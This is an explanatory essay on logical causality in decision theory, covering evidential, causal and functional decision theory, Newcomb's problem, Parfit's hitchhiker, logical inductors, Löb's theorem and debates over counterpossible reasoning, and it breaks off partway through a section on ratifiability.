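# Logical causality in decision theory, and whether environments that block experiment are fair

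## Choices, predictions and uncertainty about logic

Decision theory is the study of what an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Most of the subject works with a picture in which choices matter through their physical effects: someone flips a switch and a light comes on. Some facts, though, go along with an agent's choice although no physical influence runs from the choice to them. Suppose that someone worked out yesterday how an agent reasons and wrote down what it would do today. The note matches the choice, and nothing the agent does today can alter the ink. Logical causality is the proposed relation by which the choice, regarded as the output of a piece of reasoning, would still count as a cause of what the note says. Writers on decision theory disagree about whether any such relation exists, whether an agent could discover it by trying actions, and whether an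 environment that defeats such trials is a fair test of an agent. ("Agent" here means any chooser, human or program, whose workings are clear enough to reason about exactly.)

### Expected utility, computed two ways

An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass an exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Each outcome must be weighted by its probability *if* the agent takes the action, and the two main schools of decision theory disagree about what that "if" means.

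Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability. The probability of S given A, written P(S | A), is P(S and A) divided by P(A): of all the probability on A, the fraction on which S holds as well. It is how probable the agent would find S on learning A and nothing else. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability of a counterfactual instead, written A □→ S: if the agent were to do A, then S would hold. With each sum running over the possible states S, the formulas are:

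EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × U(A and S)

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* uses a standard pair of sentences from philosophy to illustrate the difference between indicative and counterfactual conditionals. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is true, since somebody shot him, but "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" implies a conspiracy. An agent using EDT evaluates an action by what it should believe on learning that it has taken the action, while one using CDT considers what would happen if the action were changed and everything outside its influence stayed the same.

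David Lewis gave CDT a form without counterfactuals that is often easier to compute with. Let each K be a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. Then EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K). The weights P(K) are the same for every action the agent considers.

### Newcomb's problem

The two formulas usually recommend the same action. The standard case where they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already studied the agent. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing.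 The agent knows all of this.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time whichever way the agent chooses, the figure in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, and let utility be proportional to money. By the EDT formula:

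One box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

Both boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

EDT therefore favours one-boxing by a wide margin. With these payoffs, it would still favour one-boxing if the predictor were much less accurate, as long as its accuracy was above 50.05%.

Under CDT, the agent's action does not affect a prediction already made, so the agent uses the same probability p that the opaque box is full for both choices. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of p, however accurate the predictor is.

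Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers have a good reply. Schwarz imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wishes the agent well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. Two-boxers conclude that the agent, who already knows what the friend would advise, should take both without having to ask.

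When asked why one-boxers end up richer, two-boxers answer that they themselves never had a chance at the million. Schwarz compares them to dark-haired people in front of two buttons marked "dark" and "blonde". Pressing the button that matches one's hair pays a thousand to the dark-haired and a million to the blonde. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but a dark-haired person would gain nothing by pressing it. The comparison assumes that choosing doesn't affect the prediction, just as pressing a button doesn't affect hair colour, and believers in logical causality reject that assumption.

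### Correlation, common causes and screening off

The case for two-boxing relies on an old distinction between a sign of something and a cause of it. Two events are positively correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, or P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that whenever two events are correlated in this way, either one causes the other or a third event causes both.

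His own example is a touring theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the numbers. On 10% of nights the restaurant serves tainted food, and then each actor has an 80% chance of falling seriously ill. On other nights each has a 10% chance, so each actor is ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with about 2.9% if the illnesses were independent.

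A stage manager who hears that the leading man is ill should therefore raise the probability that the leading lady is ill from 17% to about 43%. If the manager already knows the food was tainted, the leading lady's chance of illness is 80%, and news about the leading man doesn't change it. Reichenbach said that the common cause *screens off* one effect from the other, meaning that once the cause is known, neither effect gives any further information about the other. Nursing the leading man would not help the leading lady, so a manager who only wants her on stage has no reason to do it.

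EDT seems to go wrong in cases like this. Schwarz takes a story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. Suppose smoking is worth 1, cancer is worth −10, and the probability of cancer is 80% given smoking and 20% given abstaining. The EDT value of smoking is then −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7, and the value of abstaining is −10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = −2. So the agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about its genes, which looks silly. Defenders of EDT reply that the gene leads to smoking through a desire the agent can feel, and that this desire screens off the gene from the choice. Once the agent has noticed the desire, smoking gives it no further evidence about the gene, so the probability of cancer is the same whether or not it smokes, and EDT recommends smoking.

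A two-boxer sees Newcomb's problem the same way. Some earlier state of the agent (its character, its brain, its program) caused both the prediction and the choice. If the agent could inspect that state, as the smoker notices the craving, perhaps the choice would stop being evidence about the box. An agent that is a program and has read its own code seems ideally placed to do this, but whether it succeeds depends on how much it can work out from the code.

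### Being unsure of a logical fact

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows which program it runs can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input may come from a coin toss they did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and they have to look at the coin to resolve it. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and they have not done the calculation. This is *logical uncertainty*, which comes from not having reasoned far enough. They can resolve it just by thinking, because the output of a known program is a logical fact, one that mathematics or computation alone settles.

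Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about logic, so it fits only a reasoner who has already finished every computation. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then every statement logically implies that it is a 7, including 1 + 1 = 2, so anyone who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

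If an agent is a fixed program with a known input, its output is also a logical fact. The agent can't learn this fact by first simulating itself to the end, because the simulated agent would also start by simulating itself, and so on, and no level would ever finish. Adding a time limit doesn't help. A full run consists of the simulation plus whatever the agent does afterwards, so the run is always too short to contain a step-by-step simulation of itself.

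Proof can be quicker than simulation, because a short proof sometimes establishes the result of a long calculation. But it is easy to write a program that does the opposite of whatever it predicts it will do, and such a program cannot correctly predict its own action.

Knowing the answer in advance also creates a problem for EDT. A deterministic agent takes exactly one of its available actions, so an accurate enough description of it gives every other action probability zero, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. For those actions, computing P(S | A) requires dividing by zero, so EDT cannot assign them a value. An EDT agent can therefore compare its options only while it is unsure which one it will take. The alternative is to use logical counterfactuals, which describe what would have been true if the program had given a different output. Soares and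 Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory theory of these.

### Logical inductors

A reasoner who has not finished every computation needs a standard for sensible beliefs about the unfinished ones. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard based on a market with a stock for every mathematical statement. Each share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The reasoner posts prices every day, while a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved statements. *Traders* buy and sell at the posted prices. Each trader is an efficient program, meaning that the time it takes to compute its orders grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed.

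A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. A *logical inductor* is a computable market that no efficient trader exploits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states the central theorem that a logical inductor exists for every theorem-prover.

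Prices like these are useful as beliefs because traders can profit from persistent mistakes. If the price of a statement swung between 30 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 30 and selling at 60. A logical inductor rules out such unlimited profit, so every price eventually settles. By similar arguments, the settled prices obey the laws of probability. Provable statements settle at $1, refutable ones at $0, and statements with no proof below $1. The inductor also learns patterns before the theorem-prover reaches the individual cases. For example, if there is no efficient way to predict remote digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

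All these guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor can assign absurd probabilities on any finite number of days and still meet the definition, which is a serious limitation if the agent has to choose today. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the known bounds on convergence speed are poor and that their algorithm does not make decisions.

### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

The theorem-prover needs a theory to prove things in. A common choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes as the standard first-order system of arithmetic. Its axioms cover adding one, addition and multiplication on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and include the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it. Logicians can code proofs and programs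 as numbers, so PA contains statements about what programs output and about what is provable in PA itself.

PA is consistent if no statement and its negation are both provable in it. In an inconsistent system, every statement is provable, including 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, then its consistency is not provable in PA. A logical inductor over PA therefore never becomes fully certain that PA is consistent, even in the limit.

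Löb's theorem, from 1955, is that if PA proves "if A is provable in PA, then A is true", then PA proves A. This conditional expresses trust in PA's proofs of A, and PA can prove it only for those A that it proves anyway, not for every A as one might expect. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* treats this as a problem of self-trust. Gödel's result follows if A is the statement 0 = 1. If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable, and therefore that "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove 0 = 1.

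The argument behind the theorem resembles a mock proof of Santa Claus's existence in Schwarz's *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. The proof uses a sentence S, which reads "If S is true, there is a Santa Claus." Suppose S is true. Then both the conditional and its first half hold, so Santa Claus exists. This derives Santa's existence from the truth of S, which is all that S claims, so S is true without any assumption, and Santa Claus exists. There must be an error in this reasoning. But replacing "true" with "provable in PA", and Santa's existence with a sentence A, turns it into a valid proof of A, provided that PA proves the trust conditional for A. An agent that chooses by searching for proofs about its own behaviour has to take such arguments into account.

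### One computation, two places

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem is a program, and the predictor obtained a copy of its code yesterday, ran it on the same input, and filled the box accordingly. The agent has read its own code and knows what the predictor did. The common cause is the code, but knowing it doesn't remove the correlation, as knowing the common cause did in the theatre troupe example. Until the agent works out what the code outputs, it is unsure of both its choice and the prediction, and learning either would tell it the other. Knowing the output would screen off the choice from the prediction, but an agent that knows the output already knows its choice.

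The match between prediction and choice may need no more causal explanation than the match between two correct calculations of the same sum. Reichenbach's principle might seem to require a further cause, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the principle seems to need a restriction to distinct events, and that Lewis's account of distinctness excludes events where one logically entails the other.

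Soares and Fallenstein find that this attitude lowers an agent's payoff. They consider two identical deterministic agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability p to its twin cooperating. It values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, so it defects. Its twin does the same, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2. The extra point for defecting comes from outcomes in which the twins act differently, which are logically impossible.

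A causal decision theorist can grant all of this and still defect. Cooperating would be strong evidence about what the twin does, but it would not affect the twin's choice, and causal decision theory does not treat such evidence as a reason to act. The rival principle, in Arbital's wording, is "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm." An agent that follows it treats its choice as determining what the computation outputs, whether the agent or the predictor runs it. In updateless versions, the agent chooses a single rule that covers every possible observation.

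A single computation fixes both the agent's choice and the prediction. The two sides disagree about whether the agent, when it settles on one box partway through that computation, is deciding what the predictor put in the box yesterday or merely finding it out. They can disagree about this while agreeing on the physics and on how strongly the choice is correlated with the prediction.

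## What it would mean for one logical fact to cause another

An agent can decide what went into the box yesterday, rather than merely find it out, only if there is a relation between logical facts that has a direction. The predictor's result must depend on the output of the agent's program, and this order of dependence has nothing to do with time. Logical causality is supposed to be this relation. It is easy to confuse with correlation, entailment and physical causation because they hold in many of the same cases.

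Correlation is the easiest relation to distinguish from logical causation. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. But if both calculators are adding 6288 and 1048, someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, and this match is not a coincidence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on that function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*.

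Entailment is stricter than correlation, but it has no causal direction. If the predictor ran the agent's program without error, "the program outputs one-boxing" entails "the prediction was one-boxing", and the reverse also holds. Entailment is also far too common to count as causation. Given the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem entails every other, because each follows from the axioms alone. Yet some mathematical facts do seem to hold because of others. Vivek Hebbar's post *Operationalizing FDT* (13 March 2026) gives an example from the powers of 3 and 5. A positive power of 3 differs from a positive power of 5 by 2 in exactly two cases: 3 and 5, and 27 and 25. It is natural to say that there are two cases partly because 27 − 25 = 2, but odd to say that 27 − 25 = 2 because there are two cases.

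Physical causation has a direction, but it can't explain every case in which calculations agree. Two civilisations on opposite sides of the universe could each invent arithmetic and get 7336, with no signal between them and no shared history. Yudkowsky and Soares treat physical causation as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down the Paris display would have written something else if the display had been different. Levinstein and Soares (2020) hold in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that copies of the same function give the same result for logical reasons, and that their results still agree when we imagine the function giving a different one.

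### The decision procedure as a node

The usual way to turn this into a decision theory is to borrow the tools of CDT. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses an operation called *do* to work out what an action would bring about. The agent cuts the arrows that lead into its action node, sets the node to the action it is considering, and follows the outgoing arrows, recalculating every node it reaches. All other nodes keep their old values. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow leads from the action to the contents of the opaque box, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

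Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, from 2010, adds a node for the output of the agent's computation. The agent takes its observations as given and intervenes on that node, leaving the physical action to follow. Functional decision theory (FDT), the later theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, does the same but handles observations differently. Write P for the agent's beliefs, G for its graph, x for what it has observed and U for utility. The two rules are then:

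CDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | do(action = a), x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

CDT conditions on the observation x. FDT instead uses x to select the node the agent intervenes on, which is the output of its procedure given that input. This definition is self-referential, since the model P contains a node whose name includes P. That isn't a problem, because the agent needs only a label for its output, not advance knowledge of its value.

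In Newcomb's problem, the FDT graph has arrows from the function's output to both the action and the prediction. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, setting the output to one-boxing gives 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and setting it to two-boxing gives 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. EDT gets the same figures by conditioning. The two theories differ when a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. In that case, the function's output has an arrow to smoking but none to the gene, because the gene does not compute the agent's decision. Intervening on the output does not change the risk of cancer, so the FDT agent smokes.

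Yudkowsky and Soares defend this unequal treatment with a test that uses only ordinary causes. Suppose a CDT agent can sign a binding promise to one-box before the predictor examines the agent. It will sign, because signing makes a full box more likely. It will not sign a binding promise never to smoke, because signing would not change whether it has the gene. So the two problems differ in a way that matters to choice. But the agent signs the first promise because the signature is a physical cause of the prediction, and the test does not settle whether a choice made *after* the prediction has any comparable influence.

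### Parfit's hitchhiker and the logical do-operator

How a decision theory treats observations matters in a problem that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who is extremely good at judging what people will do offers a lift into town if the agent will pay on arrival, but can't enforce payment. Once safely in town, CDT and EDT agents would see that paying only costs them money, and would refuse. They can work this out beforehand, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them in the desert.

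Hebbar gives rescue a value of 1,000 and payment a cost of 1, and draws a graph in which "my algorithm pays" is a cause of "I am in town". An FDT agent is supposed to reason that paying gives 999 and refusing gives 0. To reason this way when it is already in town, it has to suppose that it would not be there if it refused. Pearl's operation does not settle whether it may suppose this. For physical causes, cutting the incoming links and conditioning on the action gives the same result whether or not one first forgets the values of everything downstream, because everything downstream is still in the future and the agent has observed none of it. In a logical graph, the agent can already have observed a downstream fact, such as its being in town, when it decides.

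Hebbar therefore separates two choices, whether to cut incoming links and whether to forget downstream facts, which combine to give four possible operations. These give the following results in the hitchhiker problem, provided the driver is just fallible enough that someone who refuses to pay could have reached town.

| | Keep observed downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming links | Pay: 999. Refuse: 1,000. The agent refuses. | Pay: 999. Refuse: 0. The agent pays. |
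| Leave incoming links | Pay: 999. Refuse: 1,000. The agent refuses. (This is EDT.) | Pay: 999. Refuse: 0. The agent pays. |

In this problem, forgetting alone determines the result. Cutting incoming links, the step that makes a theory causal rather than evidential, matters in a case that Hebbar calls logical XOR blackmail. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money is not a logical cause of survival. An agent that forgets downstream facts but leaves its incoming links in place burns the money because it treats doing so as evidence that it will survive, while an agent that also cuts those links keeps the money. Leaving the links in place also makes an agent more inclined to cooperate with distant strangers who reason as it does, because it treats its own cooperation as evidence of theirs. Hebbar is undecided between the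 two versions and doubts that an agent with sensible beliefs could ever have such a proof.

His doubt concerns a further problem, double counting. FDT, like EDT, credits a decision with what all the agent's copies do. If the agent also raises the probability of worlds that contain more copies of it, it counts the copies twice. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, for example, experimenters wake someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the other waking. On waking, she may reasonably think tails twice as likely as heads. If she also takes into account that she places her bet twice under tails, she will bet on tails at odds of 4 to 1, which is too high. Hebbar avoids this by having the agent never update on observations, which he calls very unfortunate. Even then, the agent doesn't pay in logical counterfactual mugging, where the demand for money depends on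 a mathematical fact that its choice does not influence, so it has nothing downstream of its choice to forget.

### Where the arrows come from

Everything so far takes the graph as given. Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know how to construct it, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, show that even a simple case is hard. The case is the Prisoner's Dilemma they used against CDT, with the same payoffs, except that the opponent copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. If the graph has the agent's algorithm and a random variable together determine the opponent's move, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. But the agent can't find this graph by searching the world for perfect copies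 of itself. And if some other program merely correlates with the agent's without referring to it, nobody has said whether changing one should change the other.

Hebbar proposes using conditional independence, the pattern behind Reichenbach's screening off, as evidence about where the arrows go. In the theatre troupe example, a graph with arrows from the food to each actor implies that the food screens off one illness from the other. A graph whose only arrow runs from one actor to the other does not imply this.

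His companion post, *A simple rule for causation* (February 2026), reduces this to a test. If anything is related to A but independent of B, then A does not cause B. Laziness affects whether someone carries an umbrella but is unrelated to rain, so carrying umbrellas doesn't cause rain. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent thinks it will probably one-box. An error in the predictor's arithmetic then makes a full box less likely, but is independent of what the agent's program outputs. So whether the box is filled does not cause the output. If the two are causally connected, either the output affects whether the box is filled or they share a common cause.

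One objection is that several graphs can fit the same independences. With only two correlated variables, "A causes B" and "B causes A" fit equally well. Hebbar replies that real graphs are rich enough that, when A does not cause B, some third variable will usually show this. He also thinks the independences are all he needs from the concept of causality. This is a fair answer for ordinary data, but he lists two exceptions. In a well-built control system, causal paths cancel. A good thermostat, for example, makes the later temperature independent of the earlier one, although each step causes the next. And if A has no causes apart from those it shares with B, the test can give the wrong result that A causes B.

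A flawless predictor makes the difficulty worse. If the agent is certain that the prediction and the choice match, anything related to one is equally related to the other, and no third variable can tell them apart. The method therefore can't determine the direction of the arrow in the idealised case that motivated logical causality. One could instead stipulate the direction, as Abram Demski's Law of Logical Causality does by treating anything that changes the agent's probability for its own action as downstream.

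The source of the probabilities is also a problem. A fact the agent already knows has probability 1 and is independent of everything, so an agent that knows all the facts in question will find no dependences among them. Hebbar considers three ways around this. The simplest is to give the agent a model of logical facts that it can rewind to a state in which it didn't know the answers. He doesn't propose a specific way to do this, and it is difficult because the agent must forget the value of a fact while still knowing how that fact bears on others.

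A logical inductor seems to provide the rewinding automatically, since its prices on earlier days record the probabilities it assigned before a proof arrived. The chosen day has to be early enough that the agent's output is still unsettled, but late enough that the prices already reflect that the prediction follows the output. The definition of a logical inductor doesn't guarantee that such a day exists. Its guarantees concern the long run, and by then the output may have been known for a long time.

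The remaining proposal does not depend on ignorance, so it works even for someone who knows every fact involved. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and two strings share information if the shortest program that prints both is shorter than their two separate programs combined. By analogy, two propositions are dependent if proving them together is shorter than proving each separately, because the proofs have steps in common. Since people become confident of many claims without proof, Hebbar would replace proofs with *heuristic arguments*, looser chains of reasoning that make a conclusion likely. But overlap between arguments is symmetric, so the direction of causation would again have to come from conditional independences. A commenter on the post also points out that overlap captures only positive dependence. A proof of A can never make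 B harder to prove, whereas one uncertain fact can make another less likely. Hebbar wants to check whether the resulting graphs match intuition.

His working method, more modest than any of these, is to draw the graph that seems right, compare it with the conditional dependences, and revise until the two agree. He concedes that a proper theory would remove the step that relies on intuition.

### Reasoning from an impossibility

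Even a perfect graph would leave it unclear what the agent is imagining. If its program in fact outputs one-boxing, then "the program outputs two-boxing" is false in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 = 7337 is. Philosophers call a conditional with such an antecedent a *counterpossible*. Since a contradiction implies every statement, anything follows from the false claim about the program.

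Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which this leads a decision procedure to recommend the wrong action. Three actions, High, Med and Low, lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. The procedure searches for a proof in PA that some action leads to the best outcome, and recommends the first action for which it finds one. Suppose it is advising a program that always outputs Low. PA proves that this program doesn't output Med, and therefore also proves "if it outputs Med, the outcome is 3". If the procedure tries Med before High, it recommends Med, which is worth only 2. The fault disappears when the procedure analyses its own choice, for technical reasons that depend on PA's consistency. The example still shows that logical implication is a poor substitute for "what would happen if".

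In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. He gets either a world with wholly different mathematics, and therefore different laws of nature, or one in which every proposition is true. Neither contains anything an agent could want, so a theory that compares such worlds can't recommend one-boxing. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists incompatible readings of the same false sum. On a literal reading, subtracting equal amounts from both sides yields 0 ≠ 0, and no number equals itself. On another, addition has changed to treat this one case as an exception.

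In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares had already called the problem of impossible antecedents technical rather than philosophical. They argued that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably impossible, and that people manage to think about how others predict them. An FDT agent also needs answers only to narrow questions, such as how a particular predictor's forecast would change if the agent's procedure gave another output. Yudkowsky and Soares also considered having the agent ask "what if I used a different decision function?", which involves no impossibility. This doesn't help, because the predictor modelled the function the agent actually has. For the imagined prediction to match the imagined action, the agent must still suppose that the predictor made its forecast as if that function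 had behaved differently.

The graph does answer the worry about explosion. An agent that sets a node changes only the variables its arrows lead to and leaves arithmetic alone, so it doesn't derive every consequence of a contradiction. But this requires an account of which arrows belong in the graph. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* makes much the same diagnosis, arguing that logicians can write down formal systems for counterpossibles without great trouble, but that FDT doesn't specify what depends on what. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that FDT's developers admit they have no satisfactory account of this.

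### Which computation is running?

MacAskill has a further objection, which would hold even if we had a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. FDT requires a fact about whether the predictor ran the same algorithm as the agent. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The foreign calculator might compute the negative of each sum, or it might compute the same sum as ours in a country where people write positive numbers with a dash. MacAskill thinks the physical facts don't settle which algorithm each device is running, and that the answer depends on how someone chooses to read the display. If so, whether an FDT agent should one-box depends on an arbitrary choice of notation.

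The calculators are less damaging than they look, because what one displays fixes what the other displays whether or not their algorithms are identical. An agent could track that dependence without deciding whether they are. But if any reliable mapping between two systems is enough, a great many physical processes will count as running the agent's algorithm. MacAskill imagines that some part of the American economy happens to have the same structure as the agent's procedure. Changing the output would then change the economy too, even though the economy is plainly irrelevant to the choice. A defender needs a standard that includes the foreign calculator and excludes the economy, and nobody has supplied one.

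The same issue arises when the predictor runs nothing like the agent's algorithm. Suppose that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and the predictor goes by nationality. FDT would seem to treat this as mere correlation and recommend two-boxing. Demski suggested to MacAskill that proponents of FDT could accept this verdict. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the prediction. He adds that statistical regularities and predictions differ in degree, so FDT's advice must flip somewhere along a series of tiny physical changes.

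The indeterminacy is less alarming if the graph represents the agent's own beliefs. Bayesians already accept that the description of a problem doesn't determine anyone's prior probabilities, and logical counterfactuals could be subjective in the same way. There would then be no need to answer MacAskill's question about which algorithm is "really" running. But FDT's recommendations would depend on one more thing about which reasonable agents may differ, and FDT would have a weaker claim to identify what a choice truly brings about.

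### Two ways to avoid impossible worlds

Jessica Taylor thinks the search for logical counterfactuals is a mistake. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A, takes action X, and later runs A and sees that it outputs X. When it acted, the robot felt that it could have taken Y instead. To preserve that feeling, it has to believe in a world where A outputs Y, which is incoherent. Taylor offers two descriptions of the robot's situation that don't require such a world.

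According to *counterfactual nonrealism*, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Before it acted, the robot was uncertain what it would do, so several actions were possible as far as it knew, and it could compare them using ordinary "if" statements that it could prove. Once it knows that it took X, every statement beginning "if I took Y" is trivially true, so it can no longer compare the actions. This view fits logical uncertainty well, but it makes the quality of a choice depend on what someone doesn't know, so an observer with more computing power may be unable to say whether the robot chose well. The agent can also fall into the trap of the three outcomes. If it becomes sure it will take X, it can prove that Y leads to disaster, and take X for that reason.

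Taylor came to prefer *policy-dependent source code*. One program cannot implement two policies. If the robot had taken Y on seeing code A, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been something else, say B, and it would never have seen A. The imagined world is consistent, but the counterfactual changes the past, since the programmers must have written B instead of A.

Such worlds may differ from the real one in unhelpful ways. Suppose an agent has learned over many trials that going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a world in which its code goes right after the same history. Programmers might write such code mainly in strange worlds where going right gives 100, which would make going right look attractive for reasons unrelated to the path ahead. Taylor replies that it is even stranger to imagine a program that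 perfectly maximises reward yet goes right, and that we should instead conclude that the agent was not a perfect maximiser. She grants that the idea is not yet a worked-out theory, and expects it to behave much like EDT, since both treat an action as evidence of what kind of agent took it.

### The same cases with physical causes only

A defender of physical causation can explain the hitchhiker's rescue without logical causation. A person can change which algorithm their brain runs, and this has ordinary physical effects, but they can't change what a given algorithm outputs any more than they can change a sum. On this view, the hitchhiker's disposition to pay, at the moment the driver looked, caused the rescue. That disposition was very valuable in the desert, but the payment itself only reduces the hitchhiker's bank balance.

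The causal decision theorist can therefore recommend acquiring the disposition, or signing a contract, while there is still time, but say that paying in town is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares find this unsatisfactory because, by the theory's own standard, its followers should stop using it before they meet the next predictor. Some causal decision theorists accept the inconsistency as rational.

The dispute is sharpest in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see what is in both boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first on seeing both full. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because with a 99% accurate predictor that policy has an expected value of $990,010 before the agent sees the boxes, compared with $11,000 for taking both. Schwarz agrees that most people who take one box end up with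 a million, but still calls them irrational, because anyone who sees two full boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more by taking both.

In MacAskill's counterexample to FDT, a predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if it expected the agent to go right, and nothing there otherwise. Going right costs $100. The agent has read a note saying that the predictor expected it to go right, so the bomb is there. FDT still recommends going left and burning to death, because if the agent's procedure output "left", the predictor would almost certainly have planted no bomb. FDT theorists regard this death as rare bad luck under a policy that nearly always saves $100, but MacAskill argues that the recommendation violates a constraint on any plausible theory, that an agent certain of what each option yields should take the best one. Hebbar's logical do-operator shows why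 it is difficult for a theory to recommend paying in the hitchhiker case without also recommending the left box here, since the step that makes the hitchhiker forget it has reached town also makes this agent forget the note.

Physical causation also has a problem case, which Hebbar calls the best-of-3 problem. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy can press a button. If at least two press, the agent gets $1,000, and each press costs it $1. If all three press, it gains $997. A CDT agent holds the other two copies fixed, so pressing loses a dollar if neither of them presses or if both do. Pressing helps only if exactly one of them presses, which the agent knows to be impossible, so it doesn't press and gets nothing. It would press if it thought there was more than a one in a thousand chance that the other two copies would differ.

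## The rule that whatever predicts your choice counts as its effect

In the best-of-3 problem, as in Newcomb's, CDT and EDT disagree because a choice is evidence about something it doesn't physically influence. In 2017 Abram Demski looked for conditions under which the two theories would agree, and arrived at a rule he calls the Law of Logical Causality. Under this rule, an agent must treat an event as causally downstream of its action if learning of the event would change the probability it gives to that action. Demski began from ratifiability, an older condition on choices, which helps make sense of a rule that otherwise looks absurd because it seems to turn causes into effects.

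### Choices that still look best once made

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) ranked acts by conditional expectation, as EDT does, and gave causes no role. Newcomb's problem persuaded him that this ranking could mislead, so he added a requirement in the second edition to fix it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called a decision ratifiable if the chosen act has the highest expectation under the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it. The definition relies on a gap between deciding and acting, when the agent knows what it has decided but could still do something else.

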